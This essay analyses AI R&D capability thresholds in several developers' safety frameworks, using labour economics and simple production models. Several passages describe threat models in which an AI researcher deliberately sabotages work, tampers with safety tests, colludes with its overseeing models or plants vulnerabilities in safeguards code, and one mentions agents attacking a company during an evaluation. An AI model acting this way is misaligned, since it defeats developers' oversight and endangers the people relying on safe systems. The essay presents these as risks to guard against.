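# AI safety thresholds defined by the job of an AI researcher or engineer

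## Which safety frameworks use a researcher's job as a threshold

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer links levels of AI capability, or capability thresholds, to the safeguards they require. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon have published their own. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, set in advance. A model reaching that level signals that the risk under the existing safeguards has grown meaningfully and that the developer needs to upgrade them.

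In these frameworks, a developer promises that if a model can do a certain thing, the developer will have certain protections in place before releasing the model or, at the more dangerous levels, before continuing to train it. Writing the condition down early lets staff settle whether it matters before a powerful model exists, so that they then only have to decide whether the model meets it.

Most thresholds describe harm that a person could do with a model's help, such as building a weapon or attacking a computer network. A smaller group concerns AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of producing better AI systems. Developers have defined these thresholds in two ways. A role-based threshold compares AI with the work of a kind of employee, such as an entry-level researcher. A pace-based threshold describes how much faster AI progress becomes, whoever or whatever does the work.

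AI R&D involves much more than programming. Researchers choose which ideas to try, design experiments, prepare data, train models and interpret the results. Engineers write and repair the software that runs training across thousands of chips. Some of this work is routine and easy to check, but some depends on judgement that is hard to write down, such as noticing that a promising result comes from a bug. Nearly all of it is done on a computer, so an AI system with the right access could in principle do it.

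### Why developers worry about automating AI research

The older concern is the speed of AI progress. When Anthropic added an AI R&D threshold to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it explained in the changelog that such capabilities could bring rapid and unpredictable advances, faster than the company could evaluate and address the new risks. It also hoped the threshold would serve as an early warning, because a system that can automate AI research may soon be able to automate research in other fields. OpenAI argued similarly in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that a major acceleration could leave its oversight practices unable to identify and mitigate new risks, including risks to human control of the AI system itself.

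OpenAI was still making this case in September 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a company post on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. OpenAI wrote that the fully autonomous form "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. It feared that people would lose practical control of AI development as AI systems took on more of the work.

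Sabotage is a separate concern. An AI system working as a researcher would have access to code, training runs and perhaps the tests its developer uses to judge whether models are safe. If its goals differed from its developer's (misalignment), it could deliberately do the work badly or tamper with it. OpenAI's framework has a category called "Undermining Safeguards" whose examples include deception, collusion with the models meant to oversee a system, and vulnerabilities planted in safeguards code.

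An AI system could raise one of these concerns without the other. The pace of AI progress depends on the output of a whole laboratory, while the risk of sabotage depends on what one system can access and how closely anyone checks its work. A system that did one junior employee's job, with that employee's permissions, might barely change the pace of research but still be able to corrupt an important experiment. The distinction matters when reading the thresholds because developers have changed their minds about which concern a given threshold addresses.

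### Replacing a junior researcher

Anthropic's 2024 policy had one AI R&D threshold, which a model would reach by meeting either of two conditions. The first was that it could "fully automate the work" of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The second was that it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. According to the detailed definition in the appendix, Anthropic would assess the first condition "by performance on representative tasks".

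The second condition is based on the pace of progress, which Anthropic measures in effective compute. This combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. If a new model performs as well as an old recipe would with ten times the training computation, effective compute has grown tenfold. Anthropic estimated that it grew about 35 times a year on average between early 2018 and early 2024. That figure is the product of three factors: 4.2 times a year from larger training runs, 2.8 times from better algorithms, and an informal estimate of 3 times from improvements made after the main training. Anthropic would count it as dramatic acceleration if it observed or projected double that pace, meaning two years' worth of growth in one year, which is 35 × 35 = 1,225, or roughly 1,000 times.

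Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in March 2025, made each condition a separate threshold. The junior researcher condition became AI R&D-4, and the acceleration condition became AI R&D-5. Anthropic said it wanted to clarify which thresholds would require safeguards beyond those it was then preparing. Version 2.1 evidently also dropped the phrase about representative tasks, since the phrase is absent from the detailed definition in version 2.2 (May 2025) and that version's changelog lists no change to the threshold.

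The deleted phrase had implied a method for testing the threshold, which was to choose tasks that represent the job and see whether the model could do them. After the deletion, Anthropic could weigh any evidence it thought relevant, and nobody outside the company could say in advance which results would determine whether a model had reached the threshold. AI R&D-4 kept this wording until Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026.

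The remaining definition is met when a model can fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. "Fully" rules out partial automation, in which AI does some of a role's tasks and people do the rest. "Entry-level" sets the standard at the most junior research staff. "Remote-only" presumably limits the job to what a person could do on a computer, so that a model doesn't fail because it can't do physical tasks. "At Anthropic" ties the standard to one employer, whose junior researchers may be much stronger than "entry-level" suggests to an outsider. The definition doesn't include a date, so if junior researchers pass more of their tasks to AI each year, it is unclear whether the relevant job is the one they had in 2024 or only the tasks they still do now.

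### Giving every researcher an assistant

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated April 2025, has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, when it helps as much as if each of the company's researchers had gained a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The baseline for this comparison is how those researchers worked in 2024.

OpenAI's High threshold is role-based, but it uses the role as a unit of measurement. A model can meet it without replacing anyone or behaving like an engineer. A system that could only write code, but did so superbly, might qualify if the total benefit to researchers were large enough. Partial automation can therefore meet OpenAI's threshold, but under Anthropic's wording it could not qualify, however widespread it became. The fixed baseline also has the advantage of keeping the comparison from drifting as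 staff get used to better tools, although someone still has to reconstruct how productive a researcher was in 2024.

OpenAI's High threshold refers to a mid-career engineer, but that doesn't make it a higher bar than AI R&D-4. A model could pass either threshold first, so neither is a reliable early warning for the other. A model that handles most programming for everyone in a laboratory but cannot tell when an experiment has gone wrong could pass High and fall short of AI R&D-4. If a model instead replaced every junior researcher but gave the senior ones little help, it would pass AI R&D-4, but it might not pass High if those junior researchers had contributed little.

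OpenAI's upper level, Critical, is a model that can fully automate AI R&D. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which requires AI to outperform human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies that one took about twenty weeks in 2024. The acceleration must also be sustainable for several months.

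*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, concludes that the High level for self-improvement is "not too high" and that models below it are not frightening in this respect. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, is much harsher about the Critical level. It contrasts OpenAI's fivefold speed-up with Anthropic's twofold one, and objects that OpenAI never defined a generational improvement or said how long "several months" is. It also objects that OpenAI certifies its own compliance, noting that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card (the safety document published with that model) without any external evaluator.

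The complaint about permissiveness is fair for the lagging indicator, which would be met only after three months at five times the 2024 pace, equal to fifteen months of progress at the old rate. The comparison with Anthropic is inexact, since Anthropic measures effective compute and OpenAI measures calendar time between generations. OpenAI's leading indicator could in principle be met first. But neither "superhuman research-scientist agent" nor "generational improvement" has an operational definition, so the safety margin depends on a judgement, and OpenAI has not said how it would make it. The critique proposes replacing the job-based threshold with a test, and halting when a model's time horizon passes two months, as measured by the research organisation METR and judged by an independent body. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at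 a stated success rate, in this case 50%.

### Replacing a team, or everyone

Google DeepMind and Amazon set their role-based thresholds at more advanced capabilities. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two levels for machine-learning R&D. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost.

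A team is a more demanding standard than a junior post because its members divide up work, correct each other and decide together what to try next, and an AI system would have to do all of that. The threshold also mentions cost, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI left open whether a model counts if it can do the work only at an extremely high price.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) sets the highest threshold of the four. Its threshold for automated AI R&D is AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks. It specifies no level of seniority for those researchers and no intermediate threshold. A model that clearly met this description would very probably have already passed the other three developers' thresholds, so Amazon's is poorly suited to detecting the period when AI does much of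 the research and people do the rest.

| Threshold | Whose work | Replace or assist | How much of the work | Baseline | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | Entry-level, remote-only researcher | Replace | All | The job at Anthropic, no date | ASL-3 security; a case on misalignment |
| OpenAI, High | Mid-career research engineer | Assist every researcher | Any mix with equal impact | Researchers in 2024 | High-standard security controls |
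| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | Research scientist | Exceed | All of AI R&D | Human ability | Halt development until safeguards exist on paper |
| Google DeepMind, automation level | Any team at Google improving AI | Replace | All | Comparable total cost | Tighter security; safety review |
| Amazon | Human researchers in general | Replace | All, including deployment | None stated | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |

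### What a developer must do at the threshold

Anthropic organised its safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. For AI R&D-4 it required the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is chiefly meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. The standard covers attackers including criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not state programmes that single out Anthropic. The company expected that meeting the standard would require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security and related tasks.

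AI R&D-4 also required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Where relevant, it would include evidence about what the model can do, how well its goals match its developer's intentions, and mitigations such as monitoring.

Anthropic's account of the threat suggests that the affirmative case matters more than the ASL-3 security requirement. In May 2025 the company narrowed ASL-3 security so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic justified this for AI R&D-4 by stating that the threat models generally do not depend on theft and "instead entail AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage". Protection against theft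 does little to stop sabotage by a system already working inside the company, though some ASL-3 measures, such as controls that allow only trusted code, might help slightly.

In October 2024, Anthropic justified the joint threshold by the pace of AI development and expected to need protection against theft by states, especially if development accelerated dramatically. After the split, AI R&D-5 required that level of protection (the ASL-4 Security Standard, at minimum), while AI R&D-4 kept ASL-3. The division is reasonable if one automated junior researcher is mainly a danger to its employer. But if thousands of copies of that researcher would speed up any laboratory that obtained them, the division is harder to justify, because theft would matter at the lower threshold too.

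To keep its existing safeguards, Anthropic also had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, which was called a rule-out. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Testers had to allow for scaffolding, the software and instructions around a model that let it work on long tasks, so that a weak set-up would not lead them to underestimate the model. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and shared it with the board. Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

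OpenAI requires less at its High level, where the only safeguard specific to self-improvement is a set of security controls meeting the company's High standard. It describes the level as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the larger investments in safety research, operations and security that Critical would require. If a model can pursue long sequences of actions without human direction and has also reached High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a potential response. At Critical, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

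### OpenAI's announcements since August 2026

OpenAI has announced changes to its Preparedness Framework but has so far not published a new definition of self-improvement. In May 2026, when it released a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework, and that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together.

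The existing thresholds were still in force on 1 September, when OpenAI applied one of them, for cybersecurity, to its Astra model in *Path to Astra*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for structured safety arguments before large training runs, with a framework to codify them still in preparation. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at each stage from research to release. These documents cover how OpenAI contains its models, so the April 2025 wording of High and Critical appears to stand.

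According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds on 30 November 2026. The first would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour rather than on a researcher's job. OpenAI suggested building common benchmarks from several evaluations, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. Perplexity is appealing because rival companies could compute it on the same text and compare results, which they cannot do with a standard that refers to one company's own staff.

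### Why choose a job at all

Anthropic explains in its changelogs why it wanted an AI R&D threshold, but not why the measure should be a junior employee. Readers therefore have to infer the case for using a role from the company's other choices and from the nature of the work.

A job is an attractive threshold because it is familiar. The people who judge a model at Anthropic have hired, managed and often been junior researchers, so they know what one gets done in a month and where one needs help. Few have a similar sense of what a thousandfold increase in effective compute means. A job also combines skills that tests tend to measure separately. A new researcher has to understand a vague request, find the relevant code, run the experiment, recover when it fails and tell colleagues honestly what happened. A model can score well on each of these skills in isolation and still be useless at the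 whole job, which a job-based threshold is at least meant to measure.

A threshold has to be defined before the model arrives. The strongest argument for defining it by a job is that "the work of an entry-level researcher" can be written down years ahead and keep some meaning while one test after another becomes too easy. In 2024 Anthropic stopped committing itself to particular tests in advance, on the grounds that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or prove too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed often.

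A threshold based on a job description is flexible, but it leaves more to interpretation than a test score does. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive resolved any unintended ambiguity until the next update. The company therefore wrote the standard, employed the people whose work it described, and decided how to interpret it when a model came close to meeting it. Outsiders had no way to observe the job that the published definition referred to.

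## What it means for AI to replace a researcher

Even people who know a junior researcher's job well could disagree about whether AI had automated it, because the job consists of many activities and AI may be good at only some of them. Labour economists address this by studying tasks as well as jobs. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treated work as "a series of tasks to be performed" and asked which ones a computer could do. They argued that computers replaced people in tasks with explicit rules, such as calculation, and made people more productive at tasks without them, such as solving unfamiliar problems. They also argued that a machine can take over a person's task without reproducing everything the person does. For example, cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work although they couldn't verify a signature or chat with the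 customer.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides AI R&D into stages. AI could do anything from suggesting a few hypotheses to carrying out every stage. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), the most optimistic researchers expected AI to write code and run experiments from a plain description within five years. Judging by how they said they spent their time, that could automate half or more of their work. Interviewees said AI would have to become more reliable and better at open-ended planning to automate AI research.

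A job is more than a list of tasks. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) start from the observation that employers bundle tasks into jobs, and that each worker has to be able to do every task in the bundle that a machine doesn't do. Some bundles are hard to break up. For example, most professionals file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows why they spent the money.

The effect of automating part of a job therefore depends on which part. Autor and Thompson compare two occupations in which computers took over many routine tasks between 1980 and 2018. Knowing only this, one could not have predicted what happened to employment or pay in either occupation. Accounting clerks mostly lost their easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Their numbers in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay,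 adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks lost harder tasks and kept the counting and stocking, which more people could do. Their numbers rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

### Four readings of "fully automate the work"

Applied to a researcher's post, the phrase could mean at least four things:

- AI can do every task in the job, taken one at a time.
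- AI is a drop-in replacement, meaning that it could take over the employee's post without the team reorganising its work around it.
- The team would produce as much without the person, however the AI and the remaining staff divided up the work.
- The employer would stop hiring for the post, given what AI and people each cost.

A model could satisfy some of the four before others, because it can be far better than people at some tasks in a job and far worse at others. If AI improved at everything together, as a human employee does, a model would probably satisfy all four at about the same time.

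A model can do each of a researcher's tasks and still not be a drop-in replacement. Suppose it can write code, repair a failed run and plot the results, but only when someone gives it each task with the relevant background. A junior researcher gathers that background unprompted, and may notice that Tuesday's failed run explains an odd chart on Thursday. A list of tasks easily omits this work of connecting them.

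A team can also manage without a person whose job AI cannot do. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) describes how this happened to typesetters with earlier software. Designers used to draw a page and send it to typesetters, who pasted it up and redid it when the designer marked revisions. Desktop publishing software automated only some of the typesetters' tasks, but it let designers compose pages themselves. Publishers then needed fewer typesetters and more designers.

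An employer might keep hiring people for a job that AI could do completely, either because the AI costs more than the salary or because the employer wants to train its future senior staff. The radiologist Kay Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, points out that people cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. A laboratory that will need people with that understanding in five years may have to employ some of them as juniors now.

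Anthropic's wording for AI R&D-4 fits the first two readings best, because "fully automate" seems to rule out colleagues doing the remaining work. But Anthropic's own staff did not all apply the same standard. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic partly attributed the higher estimates in a staff survey to respondents forecasting "an easier or different threshold".

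### Ten posts and 300 hours

Suppose a researcher's job takes 100 hours of work a month. AI can do tasks that used to take 80 of those hours, but a person has to spend 10 hours instructing it and checking its output. AI fails at the tasks that take the other 20 hours, so the job now needs 20 + 10 = 30 hours of human work. Ten such jobs used to need 1,000 hours a month and now need 300, which is the work of three people.

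In this example, AI can do 80% of the tasks but has not fully automated any job and could not substitute for any one employee. Yet seven of the ten employees could leave without reducing the team's output. Whether the employer would stop hiring depends on how much research it wants. An employer satisfied with its current output would not hire replacements until more than seven people had left, while one that wanted three and a third times as much output would keep all ten.

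A developer in this position could truthfully report that its model was below a threshold requiring full automation, but the report would not show that the laboratory now needed 70% less junior labour for the same work. METR makes a similar objection with a more extreme case, in which AI does all the engineering, experiments and analysis, and people only choose the direction of research. METR thinks this could still speed up AI progress enormously.

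The saving in the example depends on three assumptions. The first is that supervision takes only 10 hours per post. If it took 40 hours, the ten posts would need 600 human hours, or six people. If it took 80, there would be no saving, even though AI would still be doing 80% of the tasks. The share of tasks AI does is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to how many people a laboratory needs.

The example also assumes that three people can combine the leftovers from ten posts. The 20 hours might come in scattered pieces, each requiring knowledge of a different project. If catching up took another 10 hours per post, the laboratory would need four people. The leftover tasks might also be the hardest ones, as they were for accounting clerks. Three junior researchers might then be unable to do them, and the laboratory might need three people with more experience instead.

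### What the wordings leave open

None of the published role-based thresholds specifies how much supervision an AI system may receive and still count as doing the job. Requiring none would be unreasonable, because junior researchers have managers. A natural standard would be the supervision a junior researcher normally gets, but an hour spent checking AI and an hour spent checking a person may not be equally effective. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2004 trial in which specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that a film was clear. The software was primitive by current standards, but the trial is a reason not to assume that 10 hours of checking will catch the errors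 that matter.

It is also unclear how reliable an AI must be to replace a researcher. Junior researchers make mistakes, so the AI need not be perfect, but matching their average error rate may not be enough. In a hypothetical example from the radiologist Curtis Langlotz in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* (2026), an AI tool detects 95% of the nodules on lung scans and radiologists detect 90%. The radiologists would still catch some of the nodules that the tool missed, and if the two made their mistakes independently, together they would miss only 0.5%. Copies of one model, however, are likely to share its weaknesses. Ten copies might all misread the same experiment in the same way, when ten junior researchers might each have misread a different one, so agreement between the copies would be little evidence that they were right.

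The cost of running a model affects some risks more than others. If a model can do the whole job but costs twenty times a junior researcher's salary, nobody will run thousands of copies of it, and the pace of research may hardly change. But a single copy in a sensitive position could still do damage. A threshold that ignores cost will therefore tend to give an earlier warning, which is useful because the price may fall before the developer has its safeguards ready.

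Whether a model meets the threshold can also depend on how much time is allowed for building scaffolding, the tools around the model. The survey question that METR considered most important allowed three months and "modest" improvements to these tools. That is reasonable, since new employees also need time to settle in. But a laboratory that spent a year building software for one job might automate it with a fairly weak model, and it would be unclear whether the model had met the threshold or the engineers had redesigned the job.

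Researchers also learn on the job. One hired in January is usually much more useful by June, having learned which colleagues to ask, which data to distrust and what the team has already tried. A model may need written notes or further training to retain any of this. If the standard is a junior researcher's first week, a model could meet it long before it could match the same person after six months, and tests of short tasks would not reveal the difference.

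A "remote-only" researcher still joins calls, negotiates for computing time, asks for help and persuades colleagues that a result is real. The researcher also has passwords and permissions that a developer might sensibly withhold from a model, and the model could fail at the job for that reason alone.

Finally, it is unclear whether strength at senior tasks can make up for failure at junior ones. Autor and Thompson's model assumes that a worker who can do a difficult task can also do all the easier ones, which is a fair simplification for human staff but may not hold for AI. An AI system might devise a better training method than the laboratory's senior scientists and then lose track of which version of the data it had used. Read literally, a requirement to "fully automate" the job would not count the training method. A standard based on what the team produces would count it, and so would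 OpenAI's High threshold, which depends on total impact. A developer worried about the pace of progress would make a serious mistake by ignoring such a contribution.

### The moving baseline

A job's tasks can change while its title stays the same. Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated how far computers had shifted demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of the effect they attributed to changing tasks came from changes within occupations. Chan and colleagues expect a similar change in AI research, where people may spend more of their time checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly.

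Once junior researchers routinely hand work to AI, their job consists of supervising the AI and doing whatever it cannot yet do. A threshold defined by whatever their job is at the time therefore becomes harder to meet as AI improves.

The 100-hour example shows how large the effect can be. If the laboratory keeps three people to cover the ten old posts, each spends about 67 hours a month on tasks that AI fails at and 33 hours supervising it. The same model can do 80% of the work in the old job but none of the work in the new one.

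Suppose a better model can do half of the tasks the old one could not, but needs the same supervision. It covers 90% of the old job but only 33% of the new one, so a researcher might honestly say that AI was nowhere near able to do their work. If the laboratory reorganised again, AI's coverage of the researcher's job would return to zero.

The remaining tasks don't have to be difficult for people. AI could take over the hardest programming and leave junior staff to find missing files and ask other teams for access. Almost anyone could do that job, but AI couldn't, because the laboratory would have built it from tasks that AI did badly.

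A threshold tied to the job as it was on a fixed date does not move when the job changes. If the standard is what a junior researcher did in 2024, each improvement in AI brings it closer to that standard, whatever junior researchers do later. OpenAI's High threshold has such a date, and Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold did not. Fixing the date also has drawbacks. The old job is hard to reconstruct, and a model could pass the threshold while the laboratory still relied on people for work that had become important since that date.

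Whether a threshold should use a dated job description or the current job depends on what the developer wants to detect. A dated description shows how much human work AI has taken over, which matters for the pace of research. The current job better shows whether the laboratory could carry on without junior staff. A developer that wants early warning should use the dated description. The laboratory keeps redefining the current job around AI's weaknesses, so by the time AI can do that job, most of the change will already have happened.

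### Occupations that survived automation

The historical record suggests that jobs are rarely automated completely. Bessen examined what had become of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census by 2010. Many had disappeared, but he could attribute only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. Others disappeared because demand dwindled, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. He also checked 37 occupations, including accountants and loan officers, that researchers in 2013 had judged fully automatable. Three years later, employers had not completely automated any of them.

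Partial automation was widespread in the same period, and it often increased employment. Bessen gives the example of 19th-century weaving, in which machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. The number of weavers still grew, because cloth became so much cheaper that people bought far more of it. If weavers' hours were unchanged, output must have grown more than fiftyfold. More recently, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2% a year between 2000 and the time of Bessen's study.

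The count of one occupation in 271 is therefore a poor measure of how much work machines took over. It shows only whether an occupation survived, and weaving survived although the labour needed per yard fell to 2% of its former level. A safety threshold triggered only when an occupation vanished would have missed nearly all the automation since 1950. Bessen's evidence supports treating "fully automate" as a very demanding standard, but not assuming that little has happened until a model meets it.

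### The forecast about radiologists

Radiology is the best-known test of a forecast that AI would replace a skilled profession. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10% over the past ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers cannot find enough of them.

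The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was well placed to predict that AI would take over diagnosis from images. His advice to stop training radiologists also depended on what else they do, how hospitals work and how demand would respond. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis.

Even on image analysis, AI has performed worse in hospitals than its test results suggested. Works in Progress reports that most radiology models look for a single finding in one type of image, and that their performance can fall by up to 20 percentage points on data from a different hospital. Developers often train and test them on clear images with undisputed diagnoses, which are also the easiest cases for doctors. AI faces legal and financial obstacles too. The US public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan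 only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

It is hard to establish how much of a radiologist's job AI threatened. Works in Progress cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) averages two studies to get 66.7%, but that figure combines interpreting scans with performing procedures. If observers of a long-established profession can differ this much about its main task, an AI developer should expect disagreement about what fraction of a junior researcher's job its model can do.

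Langlotz estimates that AI could reduce the hours radiologists need to work by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. He used his own judgement for many of the inputs where he found no published measurements. He still thinks job losses are unlikely, because the number of scans keeps growing. That growth seems to protect jobs less than he suggests. Offsetting a cut of a third takes about 50% more work, and the near doubling of advanced scans over a decade that he cites amounts to roughly 40% in five years. The current shortage of radiologists and slow adoption by hospitals probably make up the difference.

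Gans argues that because radiologists are thriving despite their high exposure to AI, workers in other occupations should be more confident too. That inference is weak for AI researchers. Their employers don't need a licensed person to approve an experiment or an insurer's agreement to use a model internally, and they build the models themselves. These general-purpose models can also do a much wider range of tasks than a program that looks for one disease. Radiology is still good evidence that AI can get excellent results on a job's central task without replacing the person, but it is much poorer evidence that an AI laboratory would keep hiring.

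### Whether AI can take on the new tasks too

History may also be a poor guide because earlier machines were limited. A power loom could weave but could not learn to mend itself or sell the cloth, so people moved to work the loom could not do, and to work that had not existed before. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, find that new kinds of work have counteracted the job losses from automation, partly by creating new areas of human expertise that employers pay extra for. This depends on people doing the new work. If AI can learn a new task as soon as it appears, the process that protected earlier workers could fail.

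This worry has some support, because computers have quickly become able to do tasks once thought to require people. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of what computers could not do, because nobody could write down the rules. Machines have since learned to do both from examples. Wu sees a similar break with the past in radiology, where earlier inventions mostly gave doctors better images to interpret, but AI has begun to interpret them. Bessen also acknowledged that future AI might fully automate jobs, though he expected this in only a few occupations in the near future.

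AI might not take over the new tasks in AI research, but the survival of weavers and bank tellers is not enough to show that it won't. Supervision is the most important task to track because it is the new work AI is creating for researchers. If a later model in the 100-hour example could do 15 of the 20 leftover hours and 8 of the 10 hours of supervision, each post would need 7 human hours. One person could then cover all ten posts with time to spare, even though AI would not have fully automated any of them.

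A laboratory has good reason to keep people in that last role even if a model could fill it. A model checking its own copies might share their blind spots, and if its goals differed from its developer's, it could approve their sabotage. Chan and colleagues think automated oversight tools could be cheaper or more effective than human checking, so laboratories will be tempted to hand over supervision. If AI took over supervision and everything else that earlier models had failed at, juniors would have no tasks left to redefine their job around. A threshold tied to the current job would then stop rising, and a model that met it would also meet one tied to the job of 2024.

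## Economic models of automating one role or part of many

A laboratory could speed up its research by automating one junior job completely, as the AI R&D-4 threshold required, or by using AI for part of everybody's work. Economic models can help show which would have the larger effect. The answer depends mainly on how far extra junior work can substitute for scarce senior work. These models cover only the pace of research, not the danger that an AI system sabotages its developer.

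### Amdahl's law

The simplest model comes from computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as the other parts allow. If a share f of the work runs s times faster, the total speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The denominator is the time the whole job now takes, as a fraction of the time it took before. Suppose the tasks that take up half of a researcher's time become 10 times faster. A job that took 100 hours now takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, so the researcher gets through 100/55, or about 1.82, times as much work.

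Making AI infinitely fast at the same half of the tasks would make the whole job only twice as fast, because the other 50 hours of work remain. Extending the tenfold improvement from half of the tasks to 90% of them would make the job 5.3 times as fast. Once AI is much faster than people at some tasks, extending it to new tasks therefore helps more than making it even faster at the same ones.

The speed-up of 1.82 assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before. If experiments took less work, a researcher might run more of them and deliberate less over each, which would increase the gain. Ten hours of supervision would reduce the speed-up to 1.54.

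### Two ways to automate the same laboratory

Amdahl's law treats the laboratory as one long job. To compare roles, economists use a production function, a formula for the output that a given set of inputs yields. Suppose a laboratory has junior work J and senior work S, both equal to 1 at the start, and a fixed amount of computing power. Its output is:

(0.2 × J^r + 0.8 × S^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

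With these weights, 1% more junior work at the start raises output by about 0.2%, and 1% more senior work raises it by about 0.8%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, the laboratory needs junior and senior work in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. When σ is 1, the formula becomes J^0.2 × S^0.8. When σ is infinite, the two are perfect substitutes, so the formula becomes 0.2J + 0.8S and enough junior work can replace any amount of senior work.

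Suppose AI fully automates the junior role, and the laboratory runs enough copies to multiply junior labour by 50 while senior labour stays at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(0.2/50 + 0.8) = 1.24.

Suppose instead that AI fully automates no role but makes half of the tasks in every role 10 times faster. By Amdahl's law, J and S both rise to 1.82. In this formula, multiplying both inputs by the same number multiplies output by that number, so output is 1.82 at any elasticity.

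| Elasticity between junior and senior work | Junior role automated, 50 times the junior labour | Junior role automated, unlimited junior labour | Half of every role 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.82 |
| 0.85 | 1.81 | 3.54 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 2.19 | No limit | 1.82 |
| Perfect substitutes | 10.8 | No limit | 1.82 |

Automating the junior role produces a smaller gain than partly automating every role when the elasticity is low, and a larger gain when it is high. The gains are about equal at an elasticity of 0.85. At 0.5, the laboratory would gain 24% by automating the junior role and would meet the condition in AI R&D-4. It would gain 82% by partly automating every role, but would stay below the threshold.

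### Why the ranking flips

When the elasticity is low, senior work is the bottleneck. Fifty times as many junior staff can produce fifty times as many results, but senior staff still have to decide what to test and which results to believe. The fiftyfold increase already achieves 1.24 out of a possible 1.25, so a million more copies would add almost nothing. Partial automation does better because it also increases the amount of senior work.

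When the elasticity is high, AI juniors can make up for the shortage of seniors. For example, the laboratory might no longer need a senior scientist to pick the best of ten ideas, because junior copies can try all ten. Adding more junior labour then keeps adding value. Partial automation still requires people for half of the tasks in every job, so its gain stays at 1.82.

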